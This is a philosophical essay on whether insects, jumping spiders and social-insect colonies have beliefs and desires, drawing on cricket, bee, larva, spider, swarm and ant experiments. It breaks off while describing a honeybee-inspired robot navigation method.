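The clearest revaluation test in an insect comes from crickets. Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, trained thirsty crickets to associate a smell with water. In the standard procedure, the cricket goes without water for three days. The experimenter holds scented paper near its antennae for three seconds, then touches a drop of water to its mouth. After four such trials, a cricket normally explores a source of that smell for longer than a source of another smell.

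The day after training, some crickets drank until they stopped on their own, and then showed no significant preference for the smell. Control experiments indicated that they could still detect smells, move normally and explore. Their behaviour had changed without any new experience of the smell, as the revaluation test requires.

Longer training removed the effect. Crickets that had four trials a day for three days still preferred the smell when they were no longer thirsty. Crickets that had all twelve trials in a single day remained at least partly sensitive to how much they had drunk, so the number of trials doesn't explain the change. Similarly, rats that press a lever for food at first respond to the food's current value and later press out of habit. But habits in mammals depend more on the surroundings in which the animal learned them, whereas the crickets' response depended less on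 those surroundings after long training.

Mizunami's circuit model could explain the response of a cricket with little training without assuming that the cricket represents water. In this model, the smell excites the neurons that produce the response, but these neurons fire only if the smell also activates certain neurons that release octopamine, a chemical messenger related to noradrenaline. Drinking silences the octopamine neurons. Long training strengthens the direct connection until the smell can trigger the response without octopamine. As the model predicts, a drug that blocks octopamine abolished the response after short training but not after long training.

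Mizunami treats the octopamine neurons as carrying the value of water. But they could have this effect while signalling only "something good", as long as thirst controlled them. The cricket would then have a learned value that thirst switches on and off. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that drinking also weakened a smell preference that crickets had learned from another live cricket. This shows the effect is fairly general, but thirst could act as a switch there too.

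Flies seem to have such a switch for hunger. According to *A Fly’s Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward*, certain dopamine neurons hold back sugar memories while a fly is well fed, and a hunger signal releases the memories by inhibiting those neurons. (A recent survey, *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states*, found no significant difference in the resting activity of the mushroom body's dopamine neurons between full, thirsty and hungry flies, so hunger may matter mainly when a smell is present.)

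A response that depends on hunger may reveal little about whether an insect wants something. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* describes experiments in which researchers paired a smell with direct activation of flies' dopamine neurons instead of food. Feeding the flies afterwards suppressed most of the resulting memories, even though the smell had never been paired with food. The artificial signal may have made the flies expect sugar, but a mechanism that suppresses food-related memories in a full fly would be enough to explain this. Activating one group of dopamine neurons also produced a memory that survived seven days of unlimited food.

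### Bees that felt ill

Making the reward sickening should avoid the problem of hunger. *Toxic but Drank* (Ayestaran, Giurfa and de Brito Sanchez, 2010) tried this with honeybees held in small tubes. The bees learned that a smell meant sugar and began to extend their mouthparts in response to the smell. The researchers then touched the bees' antennae with the sugar and gave them a harmful substance, such as quinine, to drink. Ninety minutes later, the bees responded less to both the sugar and the smell.

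The bees were probably too ill to respond normally, so this result is weak evidence of revaluation. Other bees had received the sugar and the harmful substance at separate times and had no reason to connect the two, but their responses fell just as much. In a separate test, the same dose of quinine killed half the bees within two to three hours.

Mizunami cites a later honeybee experiment (Lai et al., 2020) in which pairing sugar with quinine reduced the bees' response to a smell they had learned to associate with sugar. This would be evidence that the bees represented the outcome if bees given the quinine separately from the sugar kept responding normally. Without that comparison, malaise could explain this result too.

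### Which reward was it?

Experiments with two rewards give better evidence that some insects store what a cue leads to. Simpson and White (1990), in *Associative learning and locust feeding*, gave young locusts two artificial foods for two days. One food lacked protein, the other lacked digestible carbohydrate, and each had its own smell. For four hours, the locusts then ate only one of the foods, without either smell, so they ran short of the nutrient that food lacked.

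Locusts short of protein approached the smell of the protein food significantly more often than the other smell. Locusts short of carbohydrate showed no preference. Both smells repelled untrained locusts, and the training worked by making the protein smell less repellent to locusts that needed protein.

The second group's lack of preference limits what the experiment can show. If each nutrient shortage had made locusts seek the matching smell, neither a general hunger nor a single value for each smell could have explained it. Instead, the locusts may have a single memory that affects their behaviour only when they are short of protein. Gadd and Raubenheimer (2000) report the same one-sided pattern in cockroaches. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* describes the work on locusts and cockroaches as showing that each shortage makes the insects seek the matching cue. Some of that work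 used colours, but the claim goes beyond what Gadd and Raubenheimer found with smells.

Fly larvae, whose brains have only about 10,000 neurons, provide the strongest evidence. In *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila*, Schleyer, Miura and colleagues (2015) trained larvae to associate a smell with either fructose or aspartic acid, an amino acid, at equally rewarding concentrations. They then tested the larvae on plates that contained no reward, the same reward as in training, or the other reward.

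The larvae no longer approached the smell on a plate with the same reward, where they already had what the smell led to. On a plate with the other reward, their preference kept about 68 per cent of its strength. The larvae seem to have remembered both how good the reward was and which reward it was. If they had remembered only how good it was, they should have stopped searching on both plates, and if they had remembered only which reward it was, they should have searched as strongly as ever on the plate with the other reward.

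The results with punishments are hard to explain by the larvae growing used to a taste. Larvae that had learned to associate a smell with bitter quinine fled from the smell when they were on a plate with quinine, but not on a plate with equally unpleasant salt. Larvae trained with salt did the reverse. The matching taste brought out the learned response instead of suppressing it. Growing used to fructose might still explain the results with rewards, if it dulled any memory that depended on the same taste neurons.

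Schleyer and colleagues suggest that the mushroom body has separate memory stores for different tastes, plus one for reward in general. A store that is specific to fructose, records its strength and drives a search only when there is more to gain does much of what a representation of fructose would do. This weakens the objection a mechanist could raise, that such stores make a represented outcome unnecessary. By Carruthers' later standard, on which a desire represents something together with how good it is, the larvae come close to desiring fructose.

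Putting fructose on the plate gives the larvae less to gain from searching but doesn't make fructose less valuable, so this isn't a full revaluation test. An experimenter could instead make fructose sickening while the smell paired with it was absent, leave aspartic acid harmless, and then test both smells on a plain plate. To control for illness, other larvae would get the harmful substance separately from fructose. Only the smell paired with fructose should lose its appeal, and only in larvae that had learned that fructose made them ill. No one seems to have run this test on insects, or trained them to perform a different action for each of two rewards, as psychologists have with rats.

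### Heat for sugar

An animal with several needs has to weigh them against each other. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* describes hunger and thirst as adjusting a fly's dopamine and output neurons so that the fly tends to act on its greatest need. The signals involved often spread chemically instead of passing through synapses, so the wiring diagram doesn't fully show how they work.

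Bumblebees also weigh food against harm. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C, each type marked by a different colour. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held concentrated sugar solution, but fed from them more as the unheated solution became weaker. The bees used the colours to choose, so the decision depended on memory and wasn't just a reflex that sugar had suppressed.

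The result is evidence of learned value. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the sugar in the heated feeder is worth 40 and the heat subtracts 15, leaving 25. A bee should prefer an unheated feeder whose sugar is worth 30, but not one whose sugar is worth 20. It could make this choice with one number for each feeder colour, learned from earlier visits, without representing sugar or heat when it chose. To show that the bees had an outcome in mind, an experimenter would have to lower the sugar's value away from the feeders and find that the bees accepted less heat on their very next visit.

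*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes Asian honeybees that take both food quality and the risk of predators into account when they forage. It also reports that a honeybee attacked at a food source will stop other bees from dancing for that source. The attack therefore affects how the bee treats other bees' messages as well as where it flies. A low value stored for the site might explain why the effect is specific to that place, which a general state of alarm wouldn't.

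### Optimism or appetite

Some experiments test whether good or bad events put bees into something like a mood. They use ambiguous cues, such as a colour halfway between one that signals sugar and one that doesn't. Chittka and colleagues report that bees are more reluctant to respond to these cues after a simulated predator attack, and more willing after an unexpected reward. The reward's effect depends on dopamine.

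*Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation of the second result. Unexpected sugar increases a bee's appetite, which may make it accept a more doubtful cue. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this only replaces one emotion-like explanation with another. That reply doesn't seem right, because a drive can affect behaviour without any expectation about what the cue means, much as hunger alters a fly's response to sugar. They have a better answer in more recent work that compared the explanations directly, where the evidence still supported an emotion-like bias over changes in motivation or attention.

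Optimism and appetite affect different parts of a decision. Suppose a bee approaches a cue if the chance of sugar multiplied by the value of sugar exceeds a threshold of 4. An ambiguous cue with a chance of 0.5 and a value of 6 scores 3, so the bee stays away. Optimism might raise the expected chance to 0.7, for a score of 4.2. Appetite might instead raise the value of sugar to 9, for a score of 4.5. The bee approaches in both cases, but only appetite makes it want the sugar more. Optimism is closer to a change in belief because it changes how likely the bee expects sugar to be.

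Dopamine's role doesn't show whether the bee is more optimistic or has a greater appetite, since dopamine affects both learning and how flies use memories when they are hungry. A cue that always means sugar would be more informative. If the bee already expects sugar with certainty, optimism can't raise that expectation, but a greater appetite should still make the bee approach more eagerly.

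## Whether spiders and bees plan ahead

A bumblebee that puts up with heat for stronger sugar is choosing between feeders it has already visited. Planning requires more, because the animal has to choose a means to its goal before it has tried it. A homing ant doesn't need to do this, since its home vector already points at the nest. A planner may first have to head for something that is neither food nor in the direction of the food, such as the foot of a pole. It is hard to see why an animal would go to the pole unless it had information about where the pole leads and a goal that made this information useful. Planning is therefore stronger evidence of belief and desire than navigation.

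Dennett draws a related distinction between "Skinnerian" creatures, which try out solutions in the world and repeat what works, and "Popperian" creatures, which find a solution before they act. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) argue in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are Popperian.

Carruthers bases his claim that some invertebrates make plans on jumping spiders, not bees. Spiders are not insects, and *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (Earl 2023) dates the split between the two lineages to about 550 million years ago. But spiders are also arthropods, and their brains are just as tiny. Even spiders much larger than *Portia* are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons.

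### Choosing a route from a platform

*Portia*, a jumping spider with unusually sharp eyesight, hunts other spiders, often in their own webs. In the wild it sometimes takes detours of more than a metre and loses sight of its prey on the way. Biologists had explained shorter detours by other jumping spiders as a simple habit of heading for whatever nearby object would bring the spider closer to its prey.

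Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, built an apparatus in which that habit would often fail. The test spider started on top of a 25 cm platform. From there it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod, each starting with a vertical pole and ending above a dish. A dead spider hung over one of the dishes on a human hair, and a hidden magnet jiggled it until the test spider noticed. The longest route was about 1.4 m, and the test spider was roughly a centimetre long.

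To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, cross the base and choose a pole. Once it left the platform, it could not see the prey again until it was well along the correct route. In some of the twelve set-ups it had to walk directly away from the prey, or past the wrong pole. Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 laboratory spiders once each, and none had faced a detour before.

Many spiders chose neither pole, and most of these wandered around the base and left. In every set-up, most of the spiders that did choose went to the correct pole. The position of the prey had a significant effect in five of the six pairs of set-ups. In the sixth, very few spiders chose a pole when the prey was at one of the two dishes. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider attempts a detour only when it is confident enough of the route. Alternatively, the spiders that chose neither pole may never have found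 a route, or may have lost interest.

Almost half of the spiders that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole, and spiders on the correct route were much less likely to give up there. The prey was out of sight from both poles, so the spiders must have been using other information. They may have remembered the layout. A simpler possibility is that they remembered the direction of the prey and could see that the rod ahead led the wrong way.

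### Scanning backwards from the prey

In an experiment Carruthers describes, Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew filmed where the spiders looked before they set off. The prey hung straight ahead of the viewing pole, with one route to it starting on the left and another on the right. When both routes were complete, the spiders went left and right equally often. When one had a gap, they markedly preferred the other. They scanned along the routes from the prey outwards, and looked back to the prey whenever they came to a gap. They soon concentrated on the complete route and traced it back to the pole where they would have to start climbing.

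A short rule could produce this result:

1. Look at the prey.
2. Move your gaze along any solid path that leads away from it.
3. If the path breaks off, look back at the prey and try another.
4. If your gaze reaches the foot of a pole, walk there and climb.

The rule is efficient. If there were ten separate routes and only one led to the prey, a spider that traced them from their starting points would trace 5.5 on average to find the right one. A spider that began at the prey would need to trace only one. It also wouldn't need a mental picture of the route, because the route would stay in front of it. It would only have to remember which pole to go to, and could follow the rod once it was on it.

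This fits an idea that *Extended spider cognition* (Japyassú and Laland, 2017) defends mainly for web-building. On this view, spiders may use their bodies and surroundings for some of their cognition, and so need fewer inner representations. Even so, an animal that traces a path back from a goal is planning, whether it does so with its eyes or in its imagination. The rule makes the plan very short, but it doesn't show that there is no plan.

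The rule also doesn't explain how the spider, after climbing down, recognises the correct pole from a very different angle and keeps going towards it, sometimes past the other one. A stored direction might be enough for this, and that is not much more than the goal angle in a walking fly. But the fly gets its angle from a plume edge it has already crossed, whereas the spider gets its direction from a route it has never walked. The rule doesn't explain why spiders give up on the wrong route either.

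An experimenter could test whether spiders depend on backward scanning by never showing them the prey and the routes together. The spider would first see two complete walkways, each leading to an empty box. A screen would then hide everything except the boxes and the feet of the poles, and prey would appear in one box. A spider that still went to the correct pole must have stored which pole led to which box before it had any use for the information.

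### Detours over water

Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson made the task stricter by standing the apparatus in water, which these spiders avoid. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), they tested 15 species of jumping spider with two walkways, only one of which led to prey. Every species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues put the totals at 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, or 94 per cent correct. The experimenters removed the prey as soon as the spider left the tower, so neither sight nor smell could have guided it after that. However, they counted only spiders that looked at the scene for long enough and then walked fairly directly to a walkway.

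A later experiment tested whether *Portia* takes a detour only when it has to. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, put nine dead spiders or nine pieces of brown leaf in a box across water. A roundabout walkway always led to the box, and sometimes a causeway also led straight to it.

| What the spider saw from the tower | Went straight ahead | Took the walkway | Left by the exit |
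|---|---|---|---|
| Prey, with a causeway | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves, with a causeway | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves, no causeway | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The spiders took account of both the prey and the causeway, and none took the walkway to reach leaves. But they didn't reliably take or complete the detour. 22 spiders walked to the water's edge although there was no way across, and only 12 of the 38 that chose the walkway when they needed it reached the other end within 45 minutes without doubling back.

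The rows for leaves offer slight evidence for shared use. Cross and Jackson think the spiders that saw leaves were using the causeway to escape. If so, spiders used the same causeway for two different goals. They could still see it from the ground, though, so they didn't need to remember it.

Cross and Jackson say that results like these don't fit the view that *Portia* relies only on simple rules. The results do count against a rule such as "head for the prey", but not against backward scanning, because a gaze that starts at the prey would reach the causeway first when there is one and the walkway when there isn't. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that biologists should start from what they know about the animal rather than treat the simplest explanation as the default. Jumping spiders hunt varied prey and have large brains for arachnids, so complex abilities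 would not be very surprising. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which ability the spiders used here.

### What the spider expects to find

Backward scanning would bring a spider to the right pole even if it forgot what was at the end of the route. Two experiments that Cross and colleagues review suggest that it remembers. In one, *Portia* faced a prey spider for 30 seconds before a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds. *Portia* was less likely to attack if a different species was there when the shutter rose. Turning the same prey to face another way made no difference.

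In the second experiment, *Portia* saw a number of prey, then took a detour and lost sight of them while it climbed a tower near the end. If it had first seen one or two prey and the number had since changed, it was less likely to finish the journey. It didn't react to a change from three to four or from three to six, so it may represent any number above two as "many".

These spiders apparently kept a record of the prey while they couldn't see it, and compared that record with what they found. It is less clear that the record was part of a desire. Finding either more or fewer prey than before deterred the spiders, although we might expect extra prey to attract a hungry spider. Extra prey might also be more dangerous, since the animals *Portia* hunts can hunt it too. A revaluation test, in which spiders choose between walkways to two kinds of prey, would be more informative.

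### A ball under a flower

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left some boxes nearby. The chimpanzee stacked the boxes and climbed up. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) reports that birds and elephants have since passed versions of the test. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore and colleagues published a bumblebee version in *Science*.

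The bees' "flower" was a blue ring with sugar solution, and their box was a Styrofoam ball. In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Raihani describes two phases of training. The bees first learned that the flower held sugar and, separately, that the ball would roll. They then learned to push the ball off the flower to get at the sugar. The researchers' own *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) also describes bees moving the ball to reach a reward. Bhambore's statement in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball" can therefore only mean that nobody had trained them to roll it *to* the flower.

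There were three experiments:

1. The flower was on the ceiling, too high to reach from the floor, and the chamber was too low for a bee to hover and drink. The bee had to roll the ball underneath and climb on to it. Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes.
2. A barrier hid the flower from the place where the ball started, so the bee had to push the ball through an opening. In a harder version it had to get the ball through several compartments, and a control group had no flower.
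3. There were two hidden compartments. The bee had seen which one held the flower, and had to move the ball into that one.

*Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) reports that 16 of 22 bees solved the basic task by rolling the ball into the correct pit in the floor, and then drank. Raihani points out that the bees that had never learned to move the ball for a reward all failed. Most bees also succeeded with the single barrier. In the third experiment, most of the successful bees took the ball to the correct place without trying the wrong one, according to a summary reposted in *Make a beeline for it* (Plawiuk, 2026).

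The third experiment is the best evidence against accidental success and against simple steering towards a visible flower. However, bees could rely less on memory by checking where the flower was between pushes. The researchers recorded how often each bee inspected the two compartments, including at those times. They also counted a trial as a success once the ball was in the correct compartment, whether or not the bee then used it as a step.

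Bhambore also told Kovac about a few bees that ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The paper doesn't report them, and they counted as failures. They may have been trying to reach the same goal another way, as we would expect if they wanted the sugar and weren't just repeating a trained action. But a bee that kept scrambling towards anything blue might end up in the same position.

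### A plan or a chain of associations

Bhambore and colleagues conclude that the bees' actions were directed at a goal rather than driven by associations with what they could see at the time, but don't claim that bees think like people. Raihani suspects that success depended on a learned association between moving the ball and getting food, because bees that hadn't learned it never solved the problem.

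That those bees failed doesn't settle whether bees can plan. A chimpanzee that had never handled a box might also fail Köhler's test, since even a good planner has to know what its tools can do. Bees that had never gained anything from the ball might have had no reason to touch it.

An association between moving the ball and getting food also doesn't explain where the bees took the ball. In training they pushed it away from the flower, but in the test they had to bring it to the flower. A bee that had only learned to push the ball for sugar should have pushed it in any direction. Some bees rolled the ball even without a reward, perhaps because bumblebees seem to roll balls for fun, but that doesn't explain the direction either.

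A better sceptical explanation is that training gave the bees a drive to bring ball and flower together, because the two had been side by side just before each reward. A bee attracted to both might take hold of the ball, head for the place where it remembered the flower, and arrive with the ball. It would then climb towards the blue ring and find that it could drink. This would explain the direction in which the bees moved the ball, and their success behind barriers. The bee would need to remember where the flower was, but it wouldn't have to represent the ball as something to stand on.

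Changing the height of the ceiling would distinguish this explanation from planning. Bees would first learn to push a large ball and a small ball off the flower, with equal reward for each. In the test, both balls would be on the floor and the flower on the ceiling. Under a high ceiling, only the large ball would bring the flower within reach. Under a lower ceiling, still too high to reach from the floor, the large ball would not fit beneath the flower and only the small one would help. A bee that was repeating a rewarded action, or bringing ball and flower together, would have no reason to choose a different ball when the ceiling changed. A bee that had planned to use the ball as a step should start with the large ball under the high ceiling and the small one under the low one. Only the bee's first choice would count, because it could find the right ball later by trial and error.

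## Whether a colony has beliefs of its own

When honeybees need a new home, several hundred of them choose it together, and they usually choose well without any one bee having to compare all the sites. If good choices are evidence of belief, the evidence that a colony has beliefs seems as strong as the evidence that any single bee does.

### How a swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, describe how the scouts settle on one:

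1. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, flies back and dances on the surface of the swarm, using the code that foragers use for food. Her first dance for an excellent site may have 100 or more circuits, each a waggle run and the loop back. For a mediocre site it has about a dozen.
2. Bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves, and dance for it only if they also find it good enough.
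3. Each scout keeps returning to her site and dancing for it, but each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the last, until she stops.
4. Once about 15 bees are at one site together, scouts from that site go back and press against the other bees while vibrating their wing muscles. This signal, called piping, makes the others warm up for flight. The swarm usually leaves an hour or more later.

Suppose a scout's first dance has 90 circuits for a good site and 30 for a poorer one, and each later dance has 15 fewer. Over all her trips, the scout from the good site performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the scout from the poorer site performs 30 + 15 = 45. The shrinking dances turn a threefold difference into a sevenfold one. If every 45 circuits recruited one new scout, who then danced for the same site in the same way, the poorer site's scout would only replace herself,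 while the good site's scout would recruit 7 scouts, who would recruit 49. In practice, the supply of uncommitted scouts runs out, which hurts the poorer site most.

Seeley and his colleagues tested swarms on Appledore Island, off Maine, which has almost no trees to distract the scouts. They offered each swarm four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which gives a colony the room it needs. The swarms chose the large box in four of five trials, although scouts never found it first.

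*Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher 2003) reports that in four swarms, piping began when at least 10 to 15 bees had gathered at one box, whether or not the dancers agreed. Biologists had thought that the scouts waited until all the dancers agreed. Scouts spend most of their time at the swarm, so 15 at the box means that about 150 are visiting it. In a later test, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the visitors out. Swarms then took 442 minutes on average to leave after finding the site, compared with 196 minutes with one box.

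### Stopping the other side

Scouts also interfere with one another's dances by using a stop signal, a butt of the head with a short vibration. Dancers rarely react to one signal, but several make them more likely to stop. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the visitors to each box with a different colour. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from the other box's scouts and 24 from their own box's scouts. After piping began, the numbers were 185 and 210, so scouts were now signalling dancers regardless of which box they had visited.

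A model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* helps to explain what the signals do during the choice. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and *U* the share that is uncommitted. Then

change in *A* = *γU* − *αA* + *ρUA* − *βAB*.

Uncommitted scouts find the site for themselves at rate *γ* or follow a dance to it at rate *ρ*. Committed scouts lose interest at rate *α*, and scouts from the other site stop them at rate *β*. If we subtract the matching equation for *B*, the stop signals cancel out, because each side loses equally many scouts to them:

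change in (*A* − *B*) = (*ρU* − *α*)(*A* − *B*).

A small lead therefore grows only if there are enough uncommitted scouts to recruit. If there are no stop signals and the invented values are *γ* = 0.1, *α* = 0.25 and *ρ* = 1, the two sides balance when each has 40 per cent of the scouts and 20 per cent are uncommitted. Any lead then shrinks, because the uncommitted share (0.2) is less than *α*, and the swarm stays deadlocked. Stop signals with *β* = 1.8 keep more scouts uncommitted, so the sides balance at 25 per cent each, with half the scouts uncommitted. That share (0.5) is greater than *α*, so a tiny lead grows until one site wins.

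### Two populations in a brain

Neuroscientists use similar models to explain how a monkey decides where to look. One population of neurons gathers evidence for looking left and another for looking right. Each inhibits the other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall et al., 2009) showed that competing groups of insects could in theory make the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy in much the same way. In its model of bees, scouts for one site directly persuaded scouts for the other to switch. Seeley and Visscher's team later found that this model gets stuck between equally good sites if scouts lose interest at even a very low rate. Stop signals aimed at scouts for the other site can prevent the deadlock.

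The likeness is limited because a scout examines a cavity and judges it, whereas a neuron in these models only adds up signals. Feinerman and Korman, in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, point out that single insects can often process information that matters to the whole colony, so less of the processing has to come from the connections between them.

A swarm can also split. One of the swarms that Seeley and Visscher watched took off while its dancers were still divided between two boxes. Some bees gathered on one side of a building and some on the other, the larger group flew about 40 metres, and the swarm had to settle again. Another swarm, which the zoologist Martin Lindauer studied in the 1950s, lost its queen when it split in the air.

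A more important limit for the question of belief is that these are models of choosing. If a monkey believes that there is fruit on the left, that is because it has information about the fruit that can influence this choice and others, not because two sets of its neurons inhibit each other. In a swarm, the individual scouts have the information about each cavity, so finding that they inhibit each other in a similar way doesn't show that the swarm has a belief of its own.

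### Ants that ignore a decoy

*Temnothorax* ants, which live in small colonies, also choose nests together, but an ant can choose a nest alone. Researchers can therefore give the same choice to a single ant and to a colony.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment with 26 ant colonies and two nests, A and B, that were about equally popular. The researchers then added a decoy nest that was like B but brighter inside, which these ants dislike. The decoy gives no information about whether A is better than B, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. People and other animals often come to prefer the option that the decoy resembles, but the colonies' preferences didn't change.

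In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then compared colonies with isolated ants. Isolated ants changed which of the two nests they preferred depending on the decoy they had experienced, while colonies again stayed consistent.

The likely reason is that a lone ant has to visit several nests and can compare them. A scout in a colony typically assesses only one, according to *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, and a scout that has never seen the decoy can't be misled by it.

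A colony can rank nests even when none of its members do, if its workers differ in how good a nest must be before they accept it. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* reports stable differences of this kind in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Suppose four ants accept any nest that scores at least 3, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. Two of them will accept a nest that scores 6, and three will accept one that scores 8. The better nest gets more support, although each ant only accepts or rejects a nest.

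So the colony avoids the mistake partly because its members know less, but this doesn't always help. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies did better than single ants at a difficult perceptual task but worse at an easy one. Sasaki (2013), in *Psychology of a superorganism*, found that the recruitment that helps a colony agree can also lock it into the worse option.

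### The four tests applied to a colony

The closest thing a swarm has to a belief about a site is the number of scouts committed to it. This number reflects how good the site is and also triggers the move. Like the hen's food call in Millikan's example, it both describes and directs, which counts against *separation*.

In one of Seeley and Visscher's swarms, the preference for a box outlasted the preparations to leave. Scouts had gathered at the box and begun piping when storm clouds arrived. The piping stopped, though many scouts stayed at the box, and it started again when the sky brightened. Because scouts were still visiting the box, they may have been renewing the preference rather than storing it. By the end of the afternoon, all the dances were for that box, but the next day the dancers were divided again and the swarm moved into the other one.

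There is even less evidence of *shared use*. The swarm uses its scouts' support for a site only to decide whether to move there. If the new home flooded, a scout might remember the runner-up site and lead the others to it, but this would show only that the scout's memory had a second use. To show that the colony had such a memory, an experimenter would have to remove every bee that had visited the runner-up and find that the colony still favoured it.

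A swarm passes a weak version of the *recombination* test, since any site can have any amount of support, but the timer on a garden sprinkler passes it too.

The best evidence on *revaluation* comes from ants whose preferences changed with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that 26 colonies chose between nests that differed only in entrance size, and another 28 chose between nests that differed only in darkness. All the colonies then chose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior.

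| What the colonies had to choose by | Later choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance size | Nest with the small entrance | 10 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Darkness | Dark nest | 16 of 28 | 19 of 28 |

The second change amounts to only three colonies, but the first is substantial. The colonies seem to have given more weight to the feature that had recently distinguished good nests from bad ones. This isn't a full revaluation test, because no nest lost its value while the ants were away from it. The change in weighting may also have occurred in the individual ants, and Sasaki suggested testing them outside their colonies. If lone ants showed the same change, their own memories could explain the colony's choice. If only whole colonies showed it, the information would have to lie in how the ants affect one another, and the case for a colony-level state would be much stronger.

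### Whether a swarm is an agent

Biologists describe colonies in psychological terms. In *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023) note the spread of labels such as "swarm intelligence" and "distributed cognition". Philosophers have tried to say what a group would need for such labels to apply.

The best-known account is by Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that companies, trade unions and churches can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions: an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process these states and act on them. Pettit illustrates the idea with a robot that sets bottles upright. It must register each bottle's size and position and adjust its movements to them.

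A swarm without a home does something similar. The number of scouts at each site tracks the site's quality, the swarm acts as if its goal were to move into a good site, and it can recover from failure. The swarm that split in the air settled again, built up more support for one of the boxes, and flew there about an hour later. A swarm therefore seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. But these conditions concern what a system's states do, and List and Pettit, like Dennett, attribute agency when doing so makes sense of a system's behaviour. The conditions don't require the system to store information that it could also use for a second goal.

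Bryce Huebner also defends collective minds. Blomberg, reviewing Huebner's 2013 book *Macrocognition*, describes a theory of cognition meant to cover groups from honeybee colonies to teams of physicists. Huebner cautions, in a quotation on organism.earth's *Bryce Huebner* page, that there are many kinds of collective minds, and that some are more like a honeybee's mind than an ordinary person's. So even if a swarm has a mind, it may not have the kinds of states a person has.

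Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, objects to an earlier step in such arguments. When we say that a group solved a problem, he argues, we need only mean that several agents brought about the solution, even if none of them could have done so alone. On this view, "the swarm chose the large box" is like "the neighbours moved the piano". This fits well with the position of Carruthers, who thinks each bee is an agent with beliefs and desires. It is less useful to someone who denies that bees are agents, since the swarm would then contain no agents to do the choosing.

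If making good choices is enough for having beliefs, then colonies have beliefs. Dennett's standard seems to imply this, since we can predict where a swarm will go by supposing that it wants a good home and believes that the large box is the best one available. Realists have good reason to resist this conclusion, because nobody has found information that belongs to the colony, lasts when the colony isn't acting on it, and can serve more than one goal. That a swarm consists of many small parts following simple rules is not a good reason to resist it, since the same is true of a brain.

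Realists then have to apply the same standard to single insects. A bee that reliably picks the better of two feeders gives no more evidence of belief than the swarm did when it picked the larger box. The case for belief is stronger for the forager that remembers a site overnight and waits for news of it.

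## Whether AI agents as simple as insects would qualify

If a brain can have beliefs even though its neurons follow simple rules, simple rules don't rule out beliefs in a computer program. Some programs and robots now do things that insects do, so we can apply the four tests to them.

We can't tell whether an AI agent qualifies by comparing its size with an insect's, because the tests concern how a system's states are organised, and a very small system can be organised in the right way. The smallest neural network discussed here has 868 parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns, while one map of a fly's brain and nerve cord has about 36 million synapses. These counts are also hard to compare, because a network that processes images can use the same few parameters on every part of a picture, whereas a synapse joins two particular neurons, and its effect can depend on the chemicals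 around it.

### A robot that learns the way home

Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, describe a small drone that makes learning flights modelled on honeybees' orientation flights, using a method they call Bee-Nav:

1. The drone flies loops near its home and takes pictures in all directions. It tracks its position by path integration.
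2. A neural network learns to turn each picture into a home vector. The drone's own path integration supplies the right answers, which are slightly wrong because errors build up.
3. The drone flies a preset route well beyond the area it has learned, then flies straight back by path integration.
4. By now it may be several metres off. If it is inside the learned area, the network guides it the rest of the way.

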